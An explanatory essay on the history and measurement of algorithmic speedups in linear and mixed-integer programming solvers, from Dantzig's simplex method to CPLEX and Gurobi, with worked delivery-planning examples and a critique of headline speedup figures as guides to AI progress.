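# Algorithmic progress in optimization and numerical computing, and what it suggests for AI

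## Speedups from algorithms and speedups from machines

Algorithmic progress means improving the procedures that programs follow, rather than the machines that run them. A better procedure reaches the same answer with fewer or faster operations, so a program can run faster on the same computer. The record of such gains goes back to the late 1940s in two branches of numerical computing, optimization and simulation. In optimization, a program looks for the cheapest plan, such as a delivery schedule or a refinery's production plan, that meets a list of requirements. In simulation, a program solves the equations of physics.

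Researchers study this history to learn how fast software would still improve if computers stopped improving, and whether the older fields can tell us what to expect of AI. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) looked at the record of existing algorithms because, once the most capable minds are software, they may improve as quickly as their algorithms do. In the areas she examined, which ranged from chess to factoring large numbers, algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as hardware had. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also reviews studies of optimization programs as forerunners of its own subject.

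Grace also warned that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved unusually fast (or slowly), so the older record may overstate typical progress. The record also depends heavily on how people measured that progress.

### A linear program solved by hand

A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimizing a linear cost subject to linear equations and inequalities. Suppose a firm must deliver at least 6 chilled pallets and 9 dry ones. A van costs €200 a day and carries 2 chilled pallets and 1 dry one. A lorry costs €500 and carries 1 chilled pallet and 3 dry ones. With x vans and y lorries, the firm wants to

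- minimize 200x + 500y
- subject to 2x + y ≥ 6 (chilled), x + 3y ≥ 9 (dry), x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

Assume for now that the firm can hire a fraction of a vehicle. On a graph, the plans that meet every requirement fill a region with straight edges and three corners. If a linear cost has a minimum over such a region, it has one at a corner, so we only need to price three plans. Nine vans and no lorries cost €1,800. Six lorries and no vans cost €3,000. At the remaining corner, both requirements hold exactly. The first gives y = 6 − 2x, and substituting this into x + 3y = 9 gives 18 − 5x = 9, so x = 1.8 and y = 2.4. That plan costs €1,560 and is the optimum.

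The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to corner as long as the cost falls. Starting from nine vans, it would follow an edge to the €1,560 corner and stop there, because the next corner costs more. Larger problems have too many corners to list, so the choice of route matters.

Wright (2025), in *Optimization in Theory and Practice*, gives the standard form in which any LP can be written: minimize cᵀx subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. The vector x holds the n unknowns, c holds their coefficients in the objective, and each row of the matrix A, with its entry in b, is one constraint. An extra variable for the surplus turns an inequality into an equation. For example, 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6 becomes 2x₁ + x₂ − s = 6 with s ≥ 0.

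If the firm can hire only whole vehicles, the problem becomes a mixed-integer program (MIP), a linear program in which some or all variables must be whole numbers. Rounding 1.8 and 2.4 to the nearest whole numbers gives two vans and two lorries, which carry only 8 dry pallets. Of the four ways to round the two numbers up or down, only two vans and three lorries meet both requirements, at €1,900. But three vans and two lorries also meet them, and cost €1,600. No whole-vehicle plan is cheaper, because even plans with fractions of vehicles cost at least €1,560, and whole vehicles always cost a multiple of €100.

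So the best whole-number plan may not be a rounding of the fractional one. With 50 unknowns there are about 10¹⁵ roundings, and the optimum may not be among them. Programs for MIPs therefore search for it, solving many LPs along the way and using the fractional optimum as a lower bound, much like the €1,560 in this example.

A solver is a program that takes any problem of a given class and returns a solution. An instance is one specific problem with its data, such as the delivery problem above with its particular prices and loads. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists manufacturing, transport, energy, finance and staff scheduling among the fields that use solvers. Much of the evidence here comes from old versions of the commercial solvers CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress.

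Physics problems also lead to large linear systems. The differential equation for steady heat in a metal plate relates the temperature at each point to the temperature around it. On a grid laid over the plate, this becomes the approximate rule that each point's temperature is the average of its four neighbours' temperatures, with a correction where there is a heat source. Each grid point therefore contributes one linear equation. A solid block with 100 grid points along each side gives a million equations in a million unknowns.

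### Dividing a gain between software and hardware

The algorithmic speedup is the factor by which running time falls when only the software changes and the machine stays the same. The hardware speedup is the factor by which it falls when the same software runs on a newer machine. The usual accounting multiplies them:

total speedup = hardware speedup × algorithmic speedup.

Suppose an old program takes 1,000 seconds on an old machine and 50 seconds on a new one, a hardware speedup of 20. If a new program takes 1 second on the new machine, the algorithmic speedup is 50 and the total speedup is 1,000. For one instance, the two speedups multiply exactly to the total because both are calculated from the old program's time on the new machine.

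Published totals are usually less exact than that. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports exactly these averages for MIPs, 20 for hardware and 50 for algorithms. For LPs, the algorithmic factor was about 9 and the total about 180. The hardware factor was estimated in separate small tests, one of which ran the same old LP code on a Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor. Across 33 instances, the new machine was 21 times faster on average, but individual factors ranged from 16 to nearly 47. The MIP total of 1,000 is therefore a product of averages over different instances.

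*Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) multiplies a software speedup of 580,000 for MIPs by a hardware speedup of 320,000 to get an overall speedup of about 200 billion. No one observed this speedup directly. The software factor combines comparisons between successive solver versions from 1991 to 2013, while the hardware factor starts in 1993. Multiplying the two also assumes that they are independent, which is only partly true. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) points out that programmers can write code to exploit new hardware features.

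Studies cover periods of different length, so comparing them requires a yearly rate. A speedup of S over T years corresponds to an average gain of

S^(1/T) − 1

per year. For the MIP factor of 50 over 20 years, 50^(1/20) is about 1.216, or 22 per cent a year, which is also the rate that Koch and colleagues print. At that pace speed doubles roughly every three and a half years. The LP factor of 9 comes to about 12 per cent a year and the hardware factor of 20 to about 16 per cent. Yearly rates compound in the same way as the factors do: 1.216 × 1.162 is about 1.41, so MIP solving as a whole became 41 per cent faster each year, slightly more than the sum of 22 and 16.

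Converting total speedups to yearly rates can make large differences between them much smaller. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, puts the algorithmic gain in one LP code from 1988 to 2004 at a factor of 3,300 and the machine gain at 1,600. These are yearly rates of about 66 and 59 per cent, though the gap between the totals is often cited as proof that algorithms improved faster than processors. A yearly rate is also an average, so it doesn't show when the gains came. A factor of 50 may have come from steady small improvements or from one good idea in a single year, and the two histories could lead to very different forecasts for the next five years.

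### Averages, and runs that do not finish

Speedups vary enormously between instances. Koch and colleagues compare old solvers on an old machine with new solvers on a new one, and in the selection of instances they print, the total speedup ranges from 33-fold to 43,725-fold. Any single figure for the speedup is therefore some kind of average. Solver studies usually use the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of n ratios.

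If a new solver is 2, 5 and 100 times faster on three instances, its geometric mean speedup is 10, the cube root of their product, 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 36, nearly all of it due to the third instance. Worse, the arithmetic mean depends on which time is divided by which. Dividing new times by old times gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, whose arithmetic mean is about 0.24, which implies that the new solver is only 4.2 times faster. The geometric mean of these inverted ratios is 1/10, which still implies a tenfold speedup. *How not to lie with statistics*, an article on summarizing benchmark results, recommends the geometric mean over the arithmetic mean for such ratios.

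With this measure, however, reducing an instance's solution time from two seconds to one counts exactly as much as reducing it from two days to one, though a user with hard problems may care far more about the second.

Some runs would take too long to finish, so testers stop the solver at a time limit. The true running time is then unknown, and testers commonly record the limit in its place. Suppose a new solver takes 10 seconds on an instance that the old one never finishes. For the same two solvers, the recorded speedup is 360 with a limit of one hour and 8,640 with a limit of one day.

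When Koch and colleagues applied the convention to a standard collection of MIP instances, a one-hour limit gave a speedup of 37 and a 24-hour limit gave 335. Early solvers reach the limit more often than later ones, so the convention makes them look stronger than they were. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which uses solver progress as a comparison for AI, concludes that a speedup measured under such a limit is conservative but likely to be sensitive to the limit. The choice of instances also affects the result. Discarding more of the easy instances raises the measured speedup, because they leave little time to save.

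### Gains that grow with the size of the problem

Timing old programs requires copies that still run, but researchers can work out on paper how many operations an algorithm needs. Asymptotic complexity describes how that number grows with the problem size n, ignoring constant factors. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives the example of sorting a list of file names with a method that takes 0.5(n² + n) steps. For large n the n² term dominates, so computer scientists write O(n²), meaning that the number of steps is at most some constant multiple of n².

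Replacing an n² method with one that takes n log n steps (logarithm to base 2) yields a gain that depends on the size of the problem:

| Size n | n² steps | n log n steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | about 20,000,000 | about 50,000 |

The same discovery thus speeds up one user's work by a factor of 100 and another's by 50,000, so a yearly rate computed from it means little unless one states n. Constant factors can also make the newer method slower at small sizes. If it needed 200 times as many operations as its formula suggests, it would be half as fast as the old one at n = 1,000 but still about 250 times faster at n = 1,000,000.

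Complexity bounds also describe the worst case, which users may seldom meet. Wright works through a bound for barrier methods, which solve an LP by moving through the interior of the region instead of around its corners. They need at most on the order of √n·|log ε| rounds to reach accuracy ε. Each round solves a system of linear equations, which takes up to about n³ operations, so the total grows as n^3.5·|log ε|. The simplex method has no such guarantee, and on specially built instances its work grows exponentially. These bounds favor barrier methods, but Huang and colleagues describe how most commercial solvers still include the simplex method as well, because which of the two is faster varies with the instance. Progress measured in operation counts can therefore differ from progress measured in running time over the same period.

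### Solving what was previously unsolvable

A speedup can only be calculated from two solve times, and often only one exists. Koch and colleagues follow an LP with 29 million unknowns that no available code could solve when it appeared in January 2008. CPLEX solved it in April 2009 after running for 139 days. A modern solver on a large 88-core machine takes 16.5 hours, which is about 200 times faster. We can't calculate a speedup for the progress between 2008 and 2009, although getting a solution at all was the larger gain for anyone who needed the answer.

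Of 240 MIP instances in the collection that Koch and colleagues used, 149 could not be solved by any solver from around 2001, even with a full day on a modern computer. Solvers from 2020 took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on these. The 50-fold algorithmic speedup excludes all 149 because it covers only instances that both generations could solve. The researchers reported the two results separately, which seems right because any combined score would depend mainly on the time limit.

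Grace adds that developers also want programs to be general, usable and easy to maintain, and may give up some speed for it.

Faster machines help less with unsolved problems than one might expect. If running time doubles with each added unknown, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle about ten more unknowns in the same time. Similarly, in the solver tests, Koch and colleagues found only 14 instances that took the old codes more than two hours but less than 24, so allowing twelve times as long solved few additional problems.

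## Linear programming: old codes re-run on one machine

A researcher can measure an algorithmic speedup directly by keeping an old program working and timing it against its successors on the same computer. Most such timings for linear programs come from Robert Bixby, a mathematician at Rice University who co-founded CPLEX in 1988 and later Gurobi, so he was measuring products that he also sold. *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (Bixby, 2002) gives the comparison that most later figures extend, and presents it as one person's perspective on the subject.

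### One simplex iteration

Take the delivery problem again, with x vans at €200 and y lorries at €500. With s and t for the surplus capacity, chilled and dry, its constraints become

- 2x + y − s = 6
- x + 3y − t = 9

with all four variables at least zero.

Two equations can determine only two unknowns, so the simplex method sets two of the four variables to zero and solves for the other two, which form the basis. If both are non-negative, the result is a corner of the region. At the corner with nine vans, the basis is x = 9 and s = 12, while y and t are zero. An LP with m constraints likewise has m basic variables. An iteration swaps one variable in the basis for one outside it.

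The first step, pricing, computes a reduced cost for each variable outside the basis. This is how much the total cost would change if that variable rose by one unit and the basic variables adjusted to keep the equations true. One lorry carries as many dry pallets as three vans, so hiring it saves €600 on vans and costs €500, giving a reduced cost of −€100. One more unit of dry surplus would take one more van, so its reduced cost is +€200. Only the lorry's reduced cost is negative, so y enters the basis.

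The ratio test then determines how many lorries to hire. Each lorry replaces three vans. Three vans carry 6 chilled pallets and a lorry carries only 1, so each lorry reduces the chilled surplus by 5. The vans would run out after 9/3 = 3 lorries, but the surplus runs out after 12/5 = 2.4. So the firm can hire 2.4 lorries, and s, which has reached zero, leaves the basis.

After this update the basis is x = 9 − 3 × 2.4 = 1.8 and y = 2.4, and the cost has fallen by 2.4 × €100 to €1,560. At the next pricing step the reduced costs are €20 for chilled surplus and €160 for dry surplus. Neither is negative, so no swap can lower the cost and the method stops.

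On real problems, these steps require solving systems of linear equations. Bixby and Rothberg (2003), in *Solving Linear and Integer Programs*, write out the systems using a basis matrix B, made up of the m columns of A that belong to the basic variables. For the ratio test, the code solves Bd = a, where a is the column of the entering variable and d gives the rate at which each basic variable falls. To update the reduced costs, it solves Bᵀz = e, where e has a one in the position of the leaving variable and zeros elsewhere. With 4,000 constraints, the code solves two systems of 4,000 equations in each iteration, and a run may take many thousands of iterations.

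Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, reports that in 1951 the first computer code for linear programming took 18 hours and 73 iterations on a problem with 48 equations and 71 variables, or about 15 minutes per iteration. A solver can be faster by needing fewer iterations or by spending less time on each.

### Cheaper iterations and smaller problems

One of the earliest implementations computed the inverse of B from scratch at every iteration. Bixby says the result appalled Dantzig, who then remembered Alex Orden's idea of storing the inverse as a product of simple matrices. Codes relied on that product form for over twenty years.

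In the 1970s developers moved to LU factorization, writing B as the product of a lower triangular matrix L and an upper triangular matrix U. Triangular systems are easy to solve because, taken in the right order, each equation adds only one new unknown. To solve Bd = a, the code solves Lw = a from the first equation down, then Ud = w from the last equation up.

Most of the saving comes from the zeros in the matrix, since a constraint in a practical LP usually involves only a few of the variables. For example, an airline model called LAU2 has 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables but only 101,377 non-zero coefficients, about 15 per variable out of a possible 4,420. The inverse of such a matrix may contain few zeros, but L and U can stay sparse if the code eliminates variables in a suitable order. Grötschel notes in *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* (2014) that a rule Harry Markowitz published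 in 1957 is still the method of choice for finding that order in LP codes. Because an iteration changes only one column of B, the code can also update the old factors instead of computing new ones.

In many LPs the solution d is also mostly zeros. In the 2000s, Hall and McKinnon's work on this "hyper-sparsity" let codes skip operations that would only have produced zeros.

Presolve shrinks the problem before the first iteration. If the delivery firm's model also required at least 5 chilled pallets, the existing requirement of 6 would make that row redundant, and presolve would delete it. A row such as 3x = 6 fixes x at 2, so presolve removes both the row and the variable. That may leave other rows with only one variable, which turns them into simple bounds. A postsolve step translates the answer back into the original variables. Bixby counts Whizard, a code from 1980, among the first with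 a really successful presolve.

### The dual simplex method and steepest-edge pricing

Every LP has a companion problem, its dual. Suppose an outside carrier offers to deliver the firm's pallets at p euros per chilled pallet and q per dry one. The firm will accept only if none of its own vehicles could do the work for less, so 2p + q ≤ 200 for the van and p + 3q ≤ 500 for the lorry. The carrier maximizes 6p + 9q within these limits. Its best prices are p = €20 and q = €160, the two reduced costs from the last pricing step, and its revenue is €1,560. Whenever an LP has an optimum, its dual has the same optimal value.

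The dual simplex method uses this relation to reach the optimum through plans that violate some constraints. It keeps all reduced costs non-negative and removes the violations one by one.

The method starts with no vehicles, which costs nothing but leaves the firm short of 6 chilled and 9 dry places. It covers the larger shortage first, as cheaply as possible. A dry place costs €200 by van and about €167 by lorry, so the plan becomes three lorries for €1,500, which leaves the firm 3 chilled places short. The next iteration brings in vans and gives 1.8 vans and 2.4 lorries for €1,560. The cost has risen at each step, and the first plan without a shortage is the optimum.

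C. E. Lemke published the dual simplex method in 1954. It is convenient for re-solving an LP after adding a constraint, because the old optimum typically violates the new constraint but its reduced costs stay non-negative, so the method can continue from there. Integer programming needs this kind of re-solving, and for decades codes used the dual method for almost nothing else. AMPL's *The Evolution of Computationally Practical Linear Programming* describes how it went from a curiosity to the preferred method of LP solvers. Grötschel (2024), in *Optimization and OR*, says it is the most frequently used LP method today.

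Its success also depended on better pricing, the choice among many candidates that both versions of the simplex method must make in each iteration. Dantzig's rule takes the most negative reduced cost in the primal method (his original one) and the largest shortage in the dual. It measures the gain per unit of one variable without accounting for how far the others have to move. Steepest-edge pricing divides each gain by the length of the edge along which the solution would move.

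Suppose raising one candidate variable by one unit adds €10 but changes 99 other variables by one unit each. Its edge has length √100 = 10, so the gain is €1 per unit of distance. Raising another candidate by one unit adds €6 and changes three other variables by one unit each, so its edge has length √4 = 2 and the gain is €3 per unit of distance. Dantzig's rule picks the first candidate, and the steepest-edge rule picks the second. Computing every length from scratch at each iteration would take more time than it saved, so codes update the lengths instead. Devex, a rule Paula Harris proposed at British Petroleum, reduces the computation by using approximate lengths.

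### The barrier method and crossover

Barrier methods replace the requirement x ≥ 0 with a penalty that grows without limit as any variable approaches zero. For an LP in standard form they solve

minimize cᵀx − μ(log x₁ + … + log xₙ) subject to Ax = b

for smaller and smaller values of μ. A problem with one variable shows the effect. To minimize 3x subject to x ≥ 2, minimize 3x − μ log(x − 2) instead. Setting the derivative to zero gives x = 2 + μ/3. With μ = 3 the solution is 3, with μ = 0.3 it is 2.1, and with μ = 0.003 it is 2.001. The solutions approach the true optimum of 2 from inside the region.

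Each barrier iteration takes a lot of computation because it solves a linear system that involves the whole of A, but a run needs few iterations. One example is a crew-scheduling LP with 837 constraints and 12,753,313 variables that American Airlines made available in 1989. Bixby and four colleagues solved it by "sifting". They solved the LP for a small subset of the variables, used the resulting prices to find other variables with negative reduced costs, added some of those, and repeated. The barrier code OB1 solved the first five rounds, which grew from 1,688 variables to 45,083, in at most 33 iterations each. CPLEX's primal simplex method solved the last five rounds, one of which took 648 iterations. The whole computation took 247 seconds on a Cray Y-MP supercomputer.

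A crossover ran between the two stages. A barrier run ends near the optimum but in the interior, so it doesn't yield the basis that a simplex code needs to start. Crossover moves the barrier solution to a corner and identifies the basis there. It also compensates for the numerical difficulties common in barrier methods. In the airline computation it took 31 seconds, compared with 43 seconds for the barrier run. Bixby calls this the first really fast crossover.

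Crossover is essentially a simplex computation, and simplex iterations hardly divide among processors. Barrier iterations divide well, so as extra processors speed them up, crossover takes a growing share of the total time. Crossover can also fail to finish. CPLEX solved the LP with 29 million variables in 2009, after 139 days, without crossover, and Koch and colleagues first computed an optimal basis for it in 2021.

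No single method is fastest on every model. In tests on CPLEX that Bixby and Rothberg reported in 2003, the dual simplex method was on average 2.6 times as fast as the primal, and barrier was only 1.2 times as fast as the better of the two simplex methods. But picking the fastest of the three for each model was 7.5 times as fast as always using the primal. Choosing the right method for each model therefore mattered more than the average difference between methods. On a version of the airline LP with 1.3 million variables, Bixby's slides from 2022 list 416 seconds for the dual simplex method, 93 for the primal, 26 for barrier and 12 for sifting. The dual method may be slow there because it has to examine so many variables outside the basis in every iteration.

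### LAU2, an airline model that primal simplex could not solve

The airline model LAU2 assigns aircraft types to flights. United Airlines presented it as a challenge in the late 1980s, and John Gregory of Cray Research said the airline would buy computers if someone solved it. In 1987, CPLEX 1.0 ran the model for seven hours on a Cray X-MP supercomputer without finding even one feasible corner.

The trouble was degeneracy. At a degenerate corner, some basic variables are zero, so the ratio test may allow only a step of length zero. The basis changes but the plan and its cost don't, and a run can go through many such iterations in a row. After Bixby added special handling for degeneracy, CPLEX could solve the model, though slowly. Then Gregory reported that OB1 had solved it in 1,200 seconds, and recommended giving up on the simplex method.

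Bixby guessed that the dual problem might be less degenerate. He wrote out the dual explicitly and solved it with the primal simplex method, which brought the solution time closer to that of the barrier method. A proper dual simplex code narrowed the gap further. Meanwhile, John Forrest of IBM had succeeded with devex pricing in a primal code, so Bixby added steepest-edge pricing to the dual code, which then became faster than the barrier method. Donald Goldfarb suggested a simpler variant, which widened the lead.

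Bixby later gave times for four of these methods in a single release, CPLEX 3.0, on one HP 9000/730 workstation:

| Method | Time in seconds | Multiple of the fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Primal simplex, partial pricing | 27,765 | 102 |
| Dual simplex, Dantzig pricing | 2,440 | 8.9 |
| Barrier | 1,400 | 5.1 |
| Dual simplex, steepest-edge pricing | 273 | 1 |

All the runs used the same software release and machine, so the differences in time come from the choice of method. Moving from the primal to the dual cut the time by a factor of 11, and better pricing cut it by another factor of 9. Part of the first factor comes from the primal run's partial pricing, which examines only some of the candidates in each iteration. A primal code with steepest-edge pricing might have done better. LAU2 also became a test case because primal simplex codes failed on it, so the overall factor of 102 is weak evidence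 of the speedup on ordinary models.

The dual simplex method was over thirty years old when it became a general-purpose solver, and that happened only after a rival method had beaten CPLEX on a model while a customer was waiting. Grötschel calls the dual simplex method's speed a surprise of the mid-1990s.

### The factor of 43 million

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Its example, from Martin Grötschel, was a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and linear programming algorithms of 1988, but took about one minute in 2003. This was a speedup of about 43 million times, and the council attributed a factor of 1,000 to processors and 43,000 to algorithms.

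The 82-year figure is an estimate. The model appears in Bixby's slides and has 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Bixby started the original 1988 version of CPLEX on it on 13 November 2002, using a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, and the run took 29.8 days. On the same computer, CPLEX 5.0 of 1997 took 1.5 hours, and the version of early 2003 took 59.1 seconds.

The council's numbers follow from these times:

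- 29.8 days is 2,574,720 seconds. Dividing by 59.1 gives an algorithmic speedup of about 43,600, which Bixby rounds to 43,500.
- A machine 1,000 times slower than the Pentium 4 would have needed 29,800 days, or 81.6 years.
- There are about 43 million minutes in 82 years.

The council printed no derivation, but the figures fit so closely that there is little doubt the 82 years is the algorithmic speedup measured on one model, multiplied by a round estimate of how much faster machines had become. The estimate is reasonable, since Bixby put the machine gain at 800 from 1988 to 2002 and at 1,600 up to 2004. But a 1988 workstation probably could not have loaded the model. Koch and colleagues note that in 1999 a test machine with 512 megabytes of memory, a lot by 1988 standards, could handle LPs only up to about 1.7 million variables.

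Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, lists the algorithm beside the three times as Dantzig's primal simplex. If this applies to all three runs, the whole factor of 43,500 came from better implementation of a 1947 method, and none of it from the dual or barrier methods.

Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, quote the council's passage and object that nobody can generalize about algorithms from a single case study of linear solvers. A single case is also a poor guide to linear programming itself. KDnuggets' *The Algorithm that Runs the World Can Now Run More of It* (2014) cites an LP that took about 300 seconds to solve in the 1970s and 0.2 seconds some four decades later. That is a 1,500-fold speedup, most likely around 20 per cent a year, and a large part of it came from faster processors. Later software had little room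 to improve on a problem that 1970s software could already solve in five minutes.

On Bixby's test sets, LP algorithms became faster by an average factor of 3,300 from 1988 to 2004, less than a thirteenth of the factor for the production-planning model. Gurobi's *Mathematical Optimization Past Present and Future Part 2* wrongly credits algorithms with a speedup of five million over the same years, which is the product of the 3,300 for algorithms and the 1,600 for machines. Grötschel's 2014 lecture reports the two factors separately, but it takes them from Bixby's slides, so it is not independent evidence.

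### Why the yearly rates differ

Even as yearly rates, the measurements disagree widely:

| Test | Source | Period | Algorithmic speedup | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One production-planning model | Bixby | 1988–2003 | 43,500 | 104% |
| Test sets, best of three methods against the old primal | Bixby | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 66% |
| 677 LPs | Bixby's 2002 study | 1997–2001 | 2.3 | 23% |
| LPs with more than 500,000 constraints | Bixby's 2002 study | 1997–2001 | over 20 | over 110% |
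| 56 LPs, fastest solver of each date | Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 9 | 12% |
| Large models, simplex methods only | Bixby | 2015–2022 | about 3 | about 17% |

Model size accounts for much of the spread. Between 1997 and 2001, with the same pair of codes, solving speed rose 23 per cent a year on the average LP in Bixby's tests and more than 110 per cent a year on the largest. The production-planning model, which has 1.6 million variables, fits the pattern for large models. To estimate how fast LP software was improving in those years, a forecaster would have needed to know the size of the user's problems.

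The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. Bixby compared the primal simplex method of 1988 with the fastest of three methods on each model, and acknowledged that "one can argue whether this is a legitimate approach". His earlier result, for 1988 to 2002, was a factor of 2,360. Since the best of three was 7.5 times as fast as the primal alone at about that time, the primal method itself had improved by a factor of roughly 2,360/7.5, or 315. That is about 51 per cent a year instead of 74. Users still get the larger gain if they run all three methods side by side or know which to choose.

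Koch and colleagues compared "virtual best" solvers, taking the fastest old solver and the fastest new solver for each LP. Solvers from around 2001 already offered all three methods, so the baseline included the gain from adding the dual and barrier methods. They remark that a given method in a given solver had often not become faster, and that only the fastest choice of method and solver had.

CPLEX 1.0 may also be a poor starting point. Bixby began it in 1983 as a classroom code for personal computers, while the established solvers ran on mainframes. In a comparison from the mid-1980s, the best of several personal-computer codes was 166 times slower than IBM's mainframe solver MPSX/370. The mainframe was only about 15 times faster than the personal computer, so software accounts for the remaining factor of about 11. If CPLEX 1.0 was similarly behind in 1988, part of its later improvement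 was catching up with existing solvers, and the factor of 3,300 overstates the field's progress. Using a virtual best solver avoids this problem.

The figure of 9 also has weaknesses, and several of them make it too high. Koch and colleagues chose mainly LPs from benchmark collections, which tend to contain problems that are hard for solvers, and dropped any that the old solvers finished in under ten seconds. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores, whereas most of the old codes could use only one, so some of the "algorithmic" gain comes from the extra cores. However, they also left out four of their 60 LPs because the old solvers needed more than a day, and these would presumably have raised the average.

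The hardware factor of about 20 rests partly on a test of the network simplex method, a specialized version for flows through networks. CPLEX 7 and CPLEX 12 took identical numbers of iterations on all 16 test problems and ran equally fast on the same computer, so the researchers could be fairly sure that the code had not changed between versions. The code ran 20 times as fast on average on a modern desktop processor as on a Pentium III, but only about 10 times as fast when they kept the rest of the modern machine busy.

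After all these adjustments, the difference in period probably explains most of the gap between Bixby's average and that of Koch and colleagues. Machine improvement also slowed, from 59 per cent a year in Bixby's figures to 16 per cent in theirs. In both studies algorithms and machines improved at broadly similar yearly rates, with algorithms slightly ahead in Bixby's and slightly behind in the later one. Both results fall well short of the council's claim that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded those from machines.

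### Fast years and slow years

In the mid-1980s, most people in the field thought LP software was finished. Its basic methods had hardly changed since the early 1970s, and after nearly forty years of work on the simplex method, most expected further gains to come from better hardware. Bixby tried and failed to get funding for research on LP computation in 1987 and 1988.

There was evidence against this view at the time. Martin Grötschel and Olaf Holland, who were solving travelling-salesman problems with MPSX/370, had LPs with about 1,500 constraints and 2,500 variables on which the solver took almost three hours and sometimes did not finish. But it was a theoretical advance that prompted change. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published an interior-point method that was guaranteed to be fast even in the worst case and, unlike the ellipsoid method of 1979, was also usable in practice. LP developers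 had quickly abandoned the ellipsoid method. AT&T largely failed in its attempt to sell a system based on Karmarkar's method, but other researchers connected his work to older research on logarithmic barriers, which led to OB1 and to the barrier methods in today's solvers.

Competition then improved the simplex method too. Bixby writes that barrier methods "completely reset the bar" in the 1990s and that simplex methods unexpectedly kept pace. By his figures, LP algorithms became 2,360 times faster by 2002, but only about 2.3 times faster on average from 1997 to 2001. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a roughly thousandfold speedup before 1997, or more than a doubling every year. The tests used different LPs, so this estimate is rough, but it places most of the gain in the first decade.

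Some of the speedups that users saw in those years came from both software and hardware. In the early to mid-1990s, CPLEX and the computer maker SGI together built a barrier solver that was about 40 times as fast as IBM's OSL. SGI's newest hardware contributed a factor of 3 to 4, dividing the work over eight processors contributed another factor of 4 to 5, and a better order of elimination in the linear algebra contributed a factor of 3 to 4. Customers considered the speedup useful but not essential until American Airlines and US Air considered a merger and needed to evaluate a combined fleet quickly. OSL took three to four hours to solve the model, and the new solver took five minutes.

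Linear programming (LP) algorithms improved more slowly after 2002. Bixby's figure for the cumulative speedup from algorithms rose from 2,360 in 2002 to 3,300 in 2004, about 18 per cent a year, while his figure for machines doubled. He reports no significant improvement in LP algorithms between 2004 and about 2015. Over the next seven years, simplex methods became about three times as fast on large models.

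Each of these last two claims is a single line on a slide, with no test set to support it. The claim of a lull is more credible than the claim of a recovery, because a founder of solver companies has little reason to invent a decade without progress, whereas a recovery reflects well on Gurobi's products. KDnuggets also describes the simplex world as relatively quiet since the work on hyper-sparsity.

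The two accounts of the period don't quite agree, however. Bixby's figures suggest that solvers became about 1.4 times faster from 2002 to 2004, no faster for a decade, and then at most 3 times faster, or about 4 times in all. Koch and colleagues measured a ninefold speedup between 2001 and 2020. Their extra processor cores, choice of difficult LPs and use of several vendors' solvers could explain the difference. They compared only the two ends of the period, so they can't tell whether progress stopped in between. They agree with Bixby that there was little new theory. The gains they list came from better use of sparsity, better presolve, tuned subroutines and parallel barrier methods.

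Solvers also became able to handle much larger LPs in these years, mainly because 64-bit computers could address more memory. The largest practical LP in the Xpress solver's collection has over 200 million variables and takes about an hour and a half to solve. No standard hardware and software could have solved a problem of that size in 2001. Except for very large problems, the old codes can still solve nearly every LP that the new ones can, given enough time.

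The lull does not show that LP algorithms were near a limit. Experts had concluded this once before, shortly before the fastest improvement on record. Weak demand may have contributed to the lull, since practitioners had come to regard LP as a solved problem. Hardware trends probably contributed too, because new computers mostly added cores, which the simplex method can barely use, and as of 2020 no leading solver ran on graphics processors. Bixby argued in 2015 that LP algorithms needed more research. He estimated that slow LPs were still the obstacle in about 2 per cent of integer programs, and gave the example of a scheduling model whose first LP alone took 18 hours.

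## Integer programming: one history, several measured rates

Solving a mixed-integer program involves solving many linear programs (LPs), so faster LP solving also speeds up integer programming. The largest gains, however, came from needing fewer LPs. Estimates of the total speedup vary widely, and two researchers who timed the same releases of CPLEX got factors of 68 and 29,000.

### Branch and bound

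Suppose again that the delivery firm can hire only whole vehicles, with the same prices and requirements (2x + y ≥ 6 for chilled pallets and x + 3y ≥ 9 for dry ones). Branch and bound first solves the LP relaxation, which is the same problem without the whole-number requirement. Its optimum, 1.8 vans and 2.4 lorries, gives a lower bound of €1,560 on the cost.

Since nobody can hire 1.8 vans, the solver splits the problem into one part with at most one van and another with at least two. Every whole-number plan belongs to one of the parts, and the fractional optimum belongs to neither. The solver then treats each part in the same way:

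| Constraints added | LP optimum | Cost | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 vans, 2.4 lorries | €1,560 | Split on vans |
| x ≥ 2 | 2 vans, 2.33 lorries | €1,567 | Split on lorries |
| x ≥ 2, y ≤ 2 | 3 vans, 2 lorries | €1,600 | Keep as best plan so far |
| x ≥ 2, y ≥ 3 | 2 vans, 3 lorries | €1,900 | Discard |
| x ≤ 1 | 1 van, 4 lorries | €2,200 | Discard |

No part remains open, so the €1,600 plan is optimal. The five LPs form a search tree with the original LP at its root. The last row shows how cost bounds save work. Even if that LP optimum had been fractional, the solver could have discarded every plan with at most one van, because they all cost at least €2,200 and it had already found a €1,600 plan. Each LP after the first differs from the one above it in the tree by a single variable bound, so the dual simplex method can usually re-solve it quickly.

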